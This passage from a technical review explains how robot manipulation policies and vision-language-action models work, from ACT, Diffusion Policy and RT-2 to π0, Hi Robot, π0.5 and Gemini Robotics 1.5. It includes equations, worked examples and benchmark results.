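*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) instead reduced the number of decisions. Its controller, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), takes images from four cameras and the current joint angles, and predicts the next 100 actions at once. Each action consists of 14 target positions, seven for each of two arms. At 50 actions a second, one chunk covers two seconds, so a ten-second task needs 5 decisions instead of 500.

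If a policy could predict a whole chunk as reliably as one action, the share of runs without a mistake in the example above would rise from 61% to 99.5%. The real gain is smaller, because 100 actions are harder to predict than one and the robot does not react to new images while it executes a chunk. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by training separate policies with different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400.

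Chunks help only under certain physical conditions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that long enough chunks keep a learned policy stable if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. An arm whose joint servo pulls it towards a target position roughly meets this condition, because the effect of a small push dies away. A robot balancing on one leg does not meet it and could fall during two seconds without correction.

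Executing one chunk after another also makes the arm jerk at each changeover. ACT can avoid this by predicting a new chunk at every step, so that many overlapping chunks contain a prediction for the same moment. The software averages them with weights

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*m* × *i*)

where *i* = 0 marks the oldest prediction and *m* sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose three chunks predict 30.0, 30.6 and 31.2 degrees for one joint, oldest first, and *m* is 0.1. The weights are 1, 0.90 and 0.82, and the arm moves to 30.56 degrees. A smaller *m* gives newer predictions more influence. This averaging added 3.3 percentage points to ACT's success rate, far less than chunking itself.

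People also vary in how they do a task. During training, a second network compresses each demonstrated chunk into a short code for its style, and ACT receives that code as an extra input so it doesn't have to average over styles. At run time, the software sets the code to zero. In simulation, removing the second network cut success from 35% to 2% when ACT was trained on human demonstrations, but made almost no difference when it was trained on scripted demonstrations, which do not vary.

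Zhao and colleagues tested ACT on ALOHA, a pair of arms with remote-control equipment that they built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms, and two larger arms follow. ACT learns to predict the positions of the leader arms, because the gap between each leader and the arm following it determines how hard the motors push. They recorded 50 demonstrations per task, or 100 for the cable tie, which came to 10 to 20 minutes of recordings per task.

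| Task (25 trials each) | ACT's success rate |
|---|---|
| Push a battery into a remote control | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 92% |
| Open a zip bag | 88% |
| Open the lid of a small sauce cup | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 64% |
| Thread a Velcro cable tie | 20% |

In the cable-tie task, errors added up from one stage to the next. ACT lifted the tie in 92% of trials, grasped its other end in 40% and threaded it in 20%. Black ties against a black table were hard to locate in the images. The policy also failed all ten attempts to unwrap a candy, because the seam could be anywhere on the wrapper.

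The researchers also trained the RT-1 design on the same demonstrations for the zip bag and battery tasks, and it never completed either one. This is fair evidence that predicting one action at a time works poorly for precise tasks with little data, but weak evidence about Google's own system, which learned from over 130,000 demonstrations.

### Diffusion Policy: committing to one of several good movements

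Suppose a robot must push a T-shaped block from its far side. It can go around the block on the left or on the right, and the demonstrations contain both. A policy trained to minimise its average error would output the mean of the two and drive straight into the block. A policy that divides each action value into bins and predicts a probability for each bin can keep both options as separate peaks, but if it chooses again at each step, the arm may switch back and forth between left and right. Giving every combination of action values its own bin is impractical, because seven values with 256 bins each have about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

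Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, borrowed the method behind image generators. In training, software adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the spoiled sequence and the camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and cleans it up in rounds:

*x*ᵏ⁻¹ = α(*x*ᵏ − γ ε(*O*, *x*ᵏ, *k*) + fresh noise)

Here *x*ᵏ is the action sequence when *k* rounds remain, *O* is the encoded observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ come from a fixed schedule. Different starting noise produces different action sequences, so the robot goes left in some runs and right in others. The network removes noise from the whole sequence at once, so the actions in it are consistent with each other. The robot executes part of the sequence, typically eight actions, and then the policy computes a new sequence.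 Ten rounds take about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of 20 trials on a real version of the block task after training on 136 demonstrations. The best versions of two earlier methods reached 20% and 0%. Diffusion Policy also flipped a mug in 90% of trials and folded a shirt with two arms in 75%. Across 15 simulated and real tasks, it raised success rates by an average of 46.9% over the best earlier method.

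Chi and colleagues built the denoising network in two forms. One used convolutions, which slide small filters along the action sequence and tend to smooth out sharp changes. The other was a transformer that treats each noisy action as a token and attends to the observations and earlier actions. The transformer did better where actions change quickly or the task has several stages. In simulation, with exact object positions as input, it pushed two blocks into their targets in 94% of trials, against 11% for the convolutional form. But it was harder to tune, and its success rate on the real block task was 65%, against 95% for the convolutional form. The researchers recommended trying the convolutional form first, so the gain came mainly from denoising whole sequences and only sometimes from the transformer.

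They also argued that predicting sequences protects a policy from copying pauses in the demonstrations. If a person hesitates before moving, a policy that predicts one action at a time can learn to keep a motionless arm still. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found limits to this protection. On his low-cost arm, Diffusion Policy, which predicted only 1.6 seconds ahead, hardly ever started moving until he cut the idle opening (a median of 2.8 seconds) from the demonstrations. ACT, trained with the pauses left in, predicted 3.3 seconds ahead and did not have the problem. Chunk length can't be the whole explanation, though, because π0.5, a pretrained model in the same study, usually started despite equally short chunks.

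### What these controllers could not do

ACT and Diffusion Policy had no language input. Each trained network performed one task, so a planner could switch it on but could not specify the red cup instead of the blue one. The test conditions were also similar to the training data. In the ALOHA tasks, for example, the objects varied in position along a 15-centimetre line.

Both methods remain in use for narrow jobs with enough demonstrations. Cowling compared them with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on picking out a green ball from red ones. With 12 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 trials and π0.5 in about 70%. The comparison covered one task on one arm, and the test positions were drawn the same way as the training positions.

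The pretrained models do better in wider tests. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) found that ACT was the most stable of four policies in familiar settings, but π0, the predecessor of π0.5, adapted better to new objects and positions. In the simulated flying-arm tasks of *AeroManip-VLA* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 44.6% of trials, Diffusion Policy in 33.9% and ACT in 29.5%. Across the four tabletop tasks of *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 again scored highest, while ACT averaged 33.75%.

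RT-1 could follow new instructions, but only ones that combined verbs and objects from its training data. Gopalakrishnan and Rao found that it succeeded 23% of the time when asked to apply a familiar skill to objects absent from its real-world data. Adding simulated demonstrations of picking up those objects raised the figure to 87%. When the instruction paired such an object with a skill that no demonstration had shown for it, success rose only from 7% to 33%. RT-1 also could not produce a movement unlike any in its data.

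Teaching a robot to handle every kind of object this way would take new demonstrations for each one. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, which improved on RT-1 by starting from a vision-language model that had already learned about objects from the web. Lee notes that RT-2 has billions of parameters, compared with RT-1's 35 million.

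## 2023–2024: one network that reads language and outputs actions

In 2023 Google tried two ways of giving robots more of a vision-language model's knowledge. PaLM-E, announced in March, added images to the planner's input, but its output was still text for a separate controller to carry out. RT-2, announced in July, had the vision-language model output the robot's movements directly.

### PaLM-E: images in, text out

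SayCan's language model received only text. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adds the scene by placing vectors for each camera image, or for a list of object positions, among the words of the prompt. In the kitchen, the prompt contains the instruction, the steps taken so far and the current image, and PaLM-E writes the next step. Each prompt includes a new image, so the planner's input can show that a step failed.

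On a tabletop, PaLM-E wrote about one subtask command a second, and a separate controller turned the commands into five movements a second. In the kitchen, the controller was RT-1. About 8.9% of PaLM-E's training examples came from robots, and most of the rest were images and text from the web. In one simulated task, the planner had to get a robot to push one block to another of the same colour. SayCan never succeeded, even with perfect affordances. After 40 demonstrations, PaLM-E succeeded in 80% of trials with 12 billion parameters and in 90% with 84 billion. No success rates were reported for the long tasks in the kitchen.

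PaLM-E could also detect whether the last skill had succeeded. It scored 0.91 on a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for a detector built only for this task.

The controllers remained the weak point, since Driess and colleagues wrote that these could not carry out long tasks or take complex instructions. What PaLM-E had learned from the web could affect the arm only through a short command from a small vocabulary.

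### RT-2: movements written as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected to this arrangement because the controllers below a planner do not benefit from the planner's web training. As Lee describes it, the team planned to remove the smaller model and train PaLM-E to control the robot directly. They did this with both PaLM-E and PaLI-X, another Google vision-language model, and called the result a vision-language-action model.

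RT-2 uses RT-1's 256 bins but writes the bin numbers as text. An answer such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" contains eight numbers. The first determines whether the attempt ends, the next three shift the gripper, the three after that rotate it, and the last sets how far the fingers open. If each shift could range from −5 to +5 centimetres, 128, 91 and 241 would mean about 0.0, −1.4 and +4.4 centimetres. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model answers again.

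PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the team reassigned the model's 256 least used tokens to represent actions. When the prompt asks for an action, the software lets the model choose only among action tokens, so the robot always receives a valid command.

Because an action is now a piece of text, ordinary next-token training on demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The team trained the model on RT-1's demonstrations and the original web data together, so that it would not forget what it had learned from the web. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version.

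The largest version has 55 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as RT-1, and produced one to three actions a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. Google ran the models in a data centre and sent commands to the robot over the network.

### What transferred from the web, and what did not

The team ran about 6,000 trials. The table gives success rates on instructions from the training data, on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, and on three kinds of instruction whose meaning the robot data did not cover. These three kinds involved symbols ("move coke can near 3"), simple reasoning ("move apple to cup with same color") and people in photographs.

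| Controller | Familiar instructions | Unfamiliar objects and places | Symbols | Reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92% | 32% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| RT-2 from PaLI-X, 55 billion | 91% | 62% | 82% | 46% | 53% |
| RT-2 from PaLM-E, 12 billion | 93% | 62% | 36% | 43% | 43% |

RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar instructions, so the larger network did not make the arm more skilful. But it succeeded about twice as often on unfamiliar objects and places, across more than 280 tasks, and that gap is far too large to be chance. PaLM-E's earlier training had included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without any actions.

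The best-known example is "move coke can to Taylor Swift", which required the robot to pick the right photograph out of three. Lee reports that Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told an interviewer this was the moment the approach "clicked". In tests of three celebrity instructions, run five times each, the PaLI-X version succeeded in only 8 of 15 trials and the PaLM-E version in 5. A robot that always delivered the can but chose the photograph at random would average 5. The symbol tests are much better evidence, because the PaLI-X version succeeded in 82% of 50 trials.

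The team also varied the training of the PaLI-X version and repeated the tests on unfamiliar objects and places:

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, starting from random weights | 9% | not tested |
| Web data first, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Web data first, then web and robot data together | 44% | 63% |

Most of the benefit came from starting with a model already trained on web data. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data added 11 points for the large model but only 2 for the small one, and a 2-point gain could be due to chance.

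Brohan and colleagues write that web data gave RT-2 new uses for the motions in its robot demonstrations, but no new motions. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. In a separate tabletop set-up, it found the right object but pushed a pen that rolled off the table.

### Reasoning in words before acting

The team then trained the PaLM-E version for a few hundred steps on examples that contained a short plan before the action. One example paired the instruction "I'm hungry" with a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, followed by the numbers for the movement. After this training, the model chose a rock when told to find something to use as a hammer, and an energy drink for a tired person.

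Brohan and colleagues took this as first evidence that one model could serve as both planner and controller. They reported only examples, with no success rate and no comparison with the same model acting directly. They also listed reasoning through several layers of indirection as a weakness of RT-2.

### OpenVLA: an open version

Google did not release RT-2. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters whose weights, code and training data anyone can download. It combines Llama 2, Meta's language model, with two image encoders. It was trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories and robots. Like RT-2, it divides the range of each action value into 256 bins and reuses the 256 least used tokens to represent them. The bins cover only the middle 98% of recorded values, so a few extreme movements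 do not widen every bin.

The researchers compared OpenVLA with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that Google had trained on data from the same collection. Across 29 tasks on two robots, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher, though the two models were about equal on one of the robots. RT-2-X did better on unfamiliar objects and concepts from the web. The researchers attribute this to RT-2-X having been trained on more web data and having kept web data in its robot training, whereas OpenVLA's robot training used only robot data.

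OpenVLA ran about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card, and a test of compressed versions suggests that speed matters. Rounding the weights to 8 bits slowed the model to 1.2 runs a second on the card used for the test, and success fell from 71% to 58% over 80 trials each, a drop of a little under two standard errors. Rounding to 4 bits allowed three runs a second, and success was 72%. The 8-bit version predicted recorded actions as accurately as the original, so the researchers attributed its lower success to the delay.

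According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many later systems build on OpenVLA. But OpenVLA took only one image and predicted only one action at a time, and it was far too slow for a robot like ALOHA, which needs 50 actions a second.

### π0: a second, smaller network for movement

Writing every movement as text takes many tokens. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on the models of the company Physical Intelligence, gives a figure of 140 tokens for one second of movement, based on seven action values at 20 steps a second. The model has to produce these tokens one after another.

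Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined the web knowledge of a vision-language model with the action chunks of ACT and a close relative of Diffusion Policy's denoising. They work at Physical Intelligence, which five roboticists left Google to co-found. π0 has two parts:

- PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with 3 billion parameters, processes two or three camera images and the command.
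- A new network with 300 million parameters, which they call the action expert, processes the joint angles and produces the movement.

The two parts have separate weights but share attention layers. The action expert can therefore use PaliGemma's vectors for the images and words at every layer, while PaliGemma's vectors never depend on the actions. The output is a chunk of 50 actions, each with up to 18 numbers for the arms, grippers, base and torso. For robots with fewer joints, the software fills the unused places with zeros.

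### How flow matching works

π0 produces its actions by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action by moving it along a learned path. Let *A* be a demonstrated action chunk, ε random noise of the same size, and τ a number between 0 and 1. The point on the straight line between them is

*A*^τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 this is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. Moving along the line at constant speed means moving at velocity *A* − ε. For each training example, the software draws a noise sample and a value of τ, and the network *v* has to predict that velocity from the mixed point and the observation *o*. The loss is the average of

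‖ *v*(*A*^τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε) ‖²

(The printed formula in *π0* has the difference the other way round, but the update rule given with it needs this sign.) To act, the robot's software starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

*A*^(τ+δ) = *A*^τ + δ *v*(*A*^τ, *o*)

If the action is a single number, such as a movement of +2 centimetres, and the noise sample is −1, the mixed value at τ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the velocity to predict is 2 − (−1) = 3. If the network predicts 3 at all ten steps, each step adds 0.3, and the value goes from −1 to +2.

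The method is more useful when the demonstrations disagree. Suppose half of them move left (−1) and half move right (+1). Many lines now pass through the same mixed value, some towards −1 and some towards +1, and the best prediction is their average. For this case the average can be calculated exactly:

*v*(*x*, τ) = (tanh(*x*τ/(1 − τ)²) − *x*) / (1 − τ)

where *x* is the current value and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. Ten steps of this rule give the following paths:

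| Starting noise | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.69 | −1.00 |

At first the value drifts towards the middle, because it is still mostly noise and barely indicates which movement it will become. Then it turns and, as with Diffusion Policy, ends on one of the two demonstrated movements instead of their average.

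The design is fast because the large network runs only once per chunk. Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 to encode three images, 32 for the pass through PaliGemma, and 27 for ten passes through the action expert. On robots that take 50 actions a second, the software executes 25 actions and then computes a new chunk. The team tried averaging overlapping chunks, as ACT does, but dropped it because the robot did worse.

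### What π0 could do

Black and colleagues trained π0 on open data and about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, which covered seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks. They scored each test by the share of the task completed, averaged over ten trials.

Without further training, π0 did better than OpenVLA and Octo, a small open controller, on all five test tasks. It scored near-perfectly at folding a shirt and at the easier version of clearing a table. The π0 team had retrained both other models on its own data. Even a 470-million-parameter version of π0 that did not start from a vision-language model did better than OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. On these tasks, the way a model produced actions seems to have mattered more than its size or what it had learned from web data.

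For harder tasks, the team trained π0 further on recordings of each task, from 5 hours for the simplest to more than 100 for the most complex. It then took crumpled laundry from a bin and folded it, assembled cardboard boxes and packed eggs into a carton. The tasks lasted 5 to 20 minutes, and π0 earned more than half of the available points on each. Black and colleagues acknowledged that it did not perform all of them reliably.

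In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned π0 to follow commands that each covered about two seconds of movement, then compared three ways of instructing it. In the first, π0 received only the overall task, such as "bag the groceries". In the second, a human expert gave it a series of commands, up to 30 in one run. In the third, a vision-language model acted as planner and wrote the commands. Across the three tasks, π0 did best with the expert, second best with the planner and worst with the overall task alone. The smaller version without a vision-language model followed commands less accurately and gained nothing from the expert's help. Training on two-second commands may have put π0 at a disadvantage when it received only the overall task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

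### How training on actions can damage language ability

A vision-language-action model is useful because of what it learned before robot training, which can erase some of that knowledge. Earlier, the 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E lost 87.3% of the original language model's performance on text-writing tests during its training on images and robot data. The largest version, with 562 billion parameters, lost only 3.9%. Models small enough to run several times a second may therefore be the most vulnerable to this loss.

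π0 added a second source of damage. During training, software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. These signals are called gradients. In π0, gradients from the action expert's errors flow back into PaliGemma. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide to what PaliGemma should learn, but they change PaliGemma's weights all the same.

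Danny Driess, the first author of PaLM-E, tested this with Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). In one example, a person told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in the bin for dishes, and it picked up a piece of trash instead.

The simplest protection is to freeze the vision-language model and train only the action expert. This scored 0%, because a model that has never trained on robot data does not represent what a controller needs. Another option is to remove the action expert and write the actions as tokens again. Physical Intelligence had a more compact code for this called FAST, which records the broad shape of a movement before its details and uses 30 to 60 tokens per chunk. A version of π0 that used FAST followed commands well, but it needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, and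 it took twice as long as the new method to clear a table.

Their remedy, knowledge insulation, has three parts:

1. PaliGemma learns to predict the actions as FAST tokens, so it still learns about robots through the kind of training it had before.
2. It keeps training on web data, such as image captions and questions about pictures, and on descriptions of what the robot should do next.
3. The action expert learns by flow matching at the same time, but the software blocks its gradients from reaching PaliGemma.

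The block sits in the attention layers. Attention compares a query from one position with keys from the others to set the weights, and then mixes their values. For a query *Q*ₐ from the action expert, the calculation becomes

softmax(*Q*ₐ · [sg(*K*_b), *K*ₐ]ᵀ) · [sg(*V*_b), *V*ₐ]

where *K*_b and *V*_b are PaliGemma's keys and values, *K*ₐ and *V*ₐ are the action expert's own, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The function sg leaves its input unchanged but treats it as a constant when the software computes gradients. The action expert can therefore use everything PaliGemma represents, without altering it. At run time the robot does not need the FAST tokens, and the action expert alone produces the movement.

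π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score at clearing a table. Each step of the new method takes about 20% more computation, so the saving is still large. The robot also followed commands more often, including for objects it had never seen, where the web data mattered most. When the training mixture included web data, the model followed commands well even without the block, but in a version trained on data from many robots it then completed less of the task.

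The evidence for better movement is weaker. On a set of tabletop tasks in unfamiliar places, the new method scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the FAST version scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On a simulated test of long tasks, the new method reached 85.8%. The version of OpenVLA in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which outputs continuous values instead of tokens, reached 94.5%. Driess and colleagues wrote that language following was "still far from perfect", probably because of correlations in the training data. Later tests showed that training on a narrow set of tasks can also make a controller ignore commands.

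### Does one network make the planner unnecessary?

RT-2 provided the first real support for using a single network. In a hierarchical system, the planner has to put everything the controller needs into a command. For "pick up the bag about to fall off the table", one of RT-2's demonstrations, a planner would have to describe the right bag in words that the controller could match to the image. A single network has both the instruction and the image, so nothing gets lost between two models, and nobody has to write a list of skills. *OpenVLA* adds the practical reason that robots then benefit directly when anyone improves vision-language models.

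The tests of RT-2 covered only part of what a planner does. Nearly all of the instructions asked for one short action, such as picking up an object or moving it next to another, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks with many steps.

OpenVLA and π0 received only the current images, with no record of earlier steps. If a recipe calls for two spoons of sugar, the scene may look almost the same after the first spoon as before it, in which case the policy cannot tell whether to stop. PaLM-E's prompt listed the steps already taken.

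**Indirect instructions.** RT-2's examples of more complex requests came from the version that wrote a plan before outputting actions. That version does the planner's job inside the same network, and every extra token delays the movement.

Controllers are kept small because they must run fast. *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most vision-language-action models build on vision-language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A planner that runs every few seconds can be many times larger. Larger models reason better, and PaLM-E's results suggest they also forget less of their earlier training.

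If every training recording of a robot cleaning a kitchen counter is labeled "clean the counter", the images alone are enough to predict the next movement. As Driess and colleagues point out, a model can then learn to ignore the words. Labeling each short step makes the words informative and helps train a controller that a planner can direct.

π0's own results with a planner and a person giving commands point the same way. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tried two versions of the idea, which *From π0 to π0.7* describes. Hi Robot put a separate vision-language model above a controller like π0, while π0.5 used one network that first wrote the subtask command and then predicted the movement.

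## 2025: a slow planner paired with a fast controller

Hi Robot and π0.5 were part of a wider return to two layers. From late 2024 through 2025, companies and universities built robot systems in which a large model runs a few times a second or less while a smaller network produces the movement. The systems differ most in what the large model passes to the small one. In Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5, the large model passes words. In Helix, from the robot maker Figure, and GR00T N1, from the chip maker NVIDIA, it passes vectors. In HAMSTER, it passes a path drawn on the camera image.

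### Why laboratories returned to two layers

Speed was one reason to pair a slow planner with a fast controller. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), large vision-language models often need hardware that a robot can't carry, and the company's own model took seconds to respond. Google DeepMind trained a smaller version that runs in a data centre and responds in under 160 milliseconds, and put an action decoder on the robot's own computer. Together they turn camera images into an action chunk in about 250 milliseconds. Each chunk contains several actions, so the arms still receive 50 actions a second.

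Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured in *HiRT* how slow control affects a robot's success. They compared a large vision-language model that output actions itself, about four times a second, with HiRT, which adds a small network and makes about ten decisions a second. On four real tasks with stationary objects, the large model succeeded in 71% of trials and HiRT in 70%. When the researchers moved the target across the table at a slow speed of about one centimetre a second, the large model succeeded in 48% of trials and HiRT in 75%. A small controller based on RT-1 succeeded in only 18%, so a small network alone was not enough. The researchers had not yet tried fast-moving objects.

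The other reason was the shortage of long recordings. Hi Robot's training data consists mostly of labelled skills that last one to three seconds. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *π0.5* that nobody can record enough long tasks in enough homes to cover what a robot will meet. With 20 kinds of step, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten steps. Even if only one in a billion makes sense, about 10,000 remain, whereas a laboratory can easily record the 20 steps.

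A large model without a learned controller also did poorly. Google DeepMind created Gemini Robotics-ER by further training a version of its Gemini model on spatial tasks, such as pointing at objects and proposing grasps. The model controlled a two-armed robot by writing programs, as in Code as Policies, and received new images between programs. It succeeded in 53% of trials on seven simulated tasks and 25% on three real ones. It never folded a dress successfully, mostly because its grasps were not precise enough. With ten demonstrations in its prompt, the same model output gripper positions directly and succeeded in 65% of the real trials.

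Many of these papers call the fast network "System 1" and the slow one "System 2". These are terms from psychology that Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized for quick, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. In robots, the terms describe little more than a difference in the networks' size and speed.

### Words: Hi Robot

*Hi Robot*, by Shi, Ichter and colleagues, builds both layers from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0. The planner takes the camera images and the user's request and writes a subtask command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", for the controller, π0. The planner runs again every second, or immediately when the user speaks. This timer is the termination rule, and no success detector checks whether the controller has finished.

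The planner had to learn to handle requests that no robot recording contains. A recording might carry the label "pick up KitKat", but nobody had recorded a person asking for "something sweet". The researchers generated the missing requests by working backwards:

1. Operators steered robots through whole tasks. People then cut the recordings into short skills and labelled each one. Software also extracted small corrections, such as "move the right arm to the left".
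2. A large vision-language model received the images from one moment together with the label. The researchers asked it to invent something a user might have said that would make this skill the right next step, along with a spoken reply for the robot.
3. The planner trained in the opposite direction. From the images and the invented request, it learned to predict the label and the reply.

The commands in this training data all come from skills a robot actually performed, so the planner mostly learns to issue commands the controller has practised.

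The same training lets the robot take corrections during a task. In one trial, a robot clearing a table had picked up a bowl when the user said "that's not trash". The planner immediately ran on the new sentence and the current images, and the robot put the bowl back down. Without images, the planner could not have connected "that" to the bowl.

The researchers tested three tasks: clearing a table, making a sandwich and collecting groceries from a shelf. The requests changed the usual task, for example by asking the robot to remove only the trash or to leave out the pickles. Each method had 20 trials per task, and the person scoring them did not know which method was running. The two scores were instruction accuracy, the share of the planner's commands that fitted both the request and the scene, and task progress, the share of objects that ended up in the right place.

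Hi Robot scored higher on both measures than a flat π0 and than the same controller with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as planner. Its instruction accuracy averaged more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's. The flat policy did not react to corrections and tended to pick up every object in sight. GPT-4o could choose from a list of the most common commands, but it still produced "pick up bermuda triangle" and sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full. GPT-4o is much larger than PaliGemma but had not been trained on this robot's images or skills, which suggests that specialised training mattered more than size.

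The flat policy could have failed because it had never trained on such requests, so the researchers trained another flat policy on the invented requests used to train Hi Robot. Hi Robot still led it by an average of 34% on one score and 19% on the other. Removing the invented requests from Hi Robot's training lowered its scores by more, 46% and 39%, so the data mattered at least as much as the second layer.

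When a human expert typed the commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, and Shi and colleagues concluded that most failures came from reasoning rather than movement. Three years earlier, SayCan, Inner Monologue and Code as Policies had all attributed failures to the level below the planner. Controllers had improved since then, but π0 had also trained on these three jobs, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

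The planner and controller in Hi Robot have no direct information about each other's abilities. If the controller keeps failing at a command, the planner can tell only if the images show it. Shi and colleagues suggested giving the planner feedback on the controller's success, and noted that one network could do both jobs.

### Words inside one network: π0.5

Black and colleagues describe π0.5's two steps, writing a subtask command and then predicting the movement, as a product of two probabilities:

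π(*a*, *c* | *o*, *g*) = π(*c* | *o*, *g*) × π(*a* | *o*, *c*)

*g* is the user's request, *o* is the observation (the images and the robot's joint positions), *c* is the subtask command, and *a* is the action chunk. The request *g* appears only in the first factor. The layers share weights, but the subtask command that connects them is still a sentence. If a user asks the robot to put away the dishes gently and the network writes "pick up the plate", the part that produces the movement does not receive the word "gently".

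The model sets 18 or 19 values 50 times a second to move two arms, a wheeled base and an adjustable torso. It writes new commands less often. Its training data includes about 400 hours of recordings from robots of this type in about 100 homes, which made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and pictures labelled with the right next step. For a later phase, experts directed the robot one step at a time using only typed or spoken commands, while the learned controller moved it. These sessions served as training examples of good planning.

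Black and colleagues then tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Each task took about two to five minutes. In mock rooms, a model trained on recordings from 104 places did about as well as one also trained on recordings from the test rooms.

To find out how much the written commands contributed, the researchers kept the controller and changed only the source of the commands:

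| Source of commands | Result |
|---|---|
| π0.5 itself | best |
| None, but training included subtask labels | second best |
| Expert human | below π0.5 |
| π0.5 trained without the experts' spoken sessions | clearly worse |
| π0.5 trained without web data | clearly worse |
| None, and no subtask labels in training | clearly worse |
| GPT-4, choosing from a list of common commands | worst |

The most informative result is in the second row, where the network trained on subtask labels but wrote no commands at run time and still kept much of the benefit. Part of the advantage that researchers credit to a planner may therefore come from better labels in training. The human result does not prove that π0.5 plans better than a person, because the expert's commands may have come later than the model's or used words the controller had seen less often.

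The network sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting items away. It also had little memory, which Black and colleagues expected to matter when a robot must remember where things are or move between rooms.

### Words at several levels: Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses a planner to direct a controller. The planner, which the team calls the orchestrator, is a newer version of Gemini Robotics-ER. It takes the user's request, can search the web, divides the task into steps and judges when each step is finished. The controller is a vision-language-action model that also reasons in words, writing short notes before it moves.

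Suppose the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then issues an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The controller breaks this down in text into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and can break those down again into movements like closing the gripper.

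The team found that the notes improved progress on multi-step tasks. People can also read them. In one recording, a water bottle slipped out of a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left. Without getting a new plan from the orchestrator, the controller wrote in its next note to pick the bottle up with the left hand.

The main comparison covered eight long tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot. Some required a web search, for example to sort trash by the local rules. Others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked, or to complete nine steps in a row. The controller alone, with its notes, reached progress scores of up to 44%. The full system often came close to 80%. When the team replaced its specialised orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, progress on the more complex tasks fell by nearly half. The team then sorted the failures by cause:

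| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| **Total** | **44.5%** | **22%** |

Both columns use the same controller. Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points of improvement. With the stronger orchestrator, wrong plans and failed movements were equally common, so improving the planner further would remove less than half of the remaining failures. The controller also failed less often with the stronger orchestrator. This may be because clearer instructions were easier to carry out, but the difference could be chance.

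Both companies reported that in 2025 a general-purpose model that had not trained on robot data planned worse than a model trained for the job. Each company had developed the winning model in its own comparison.

### Vectors: Helix, GR00T N1 and HiRT

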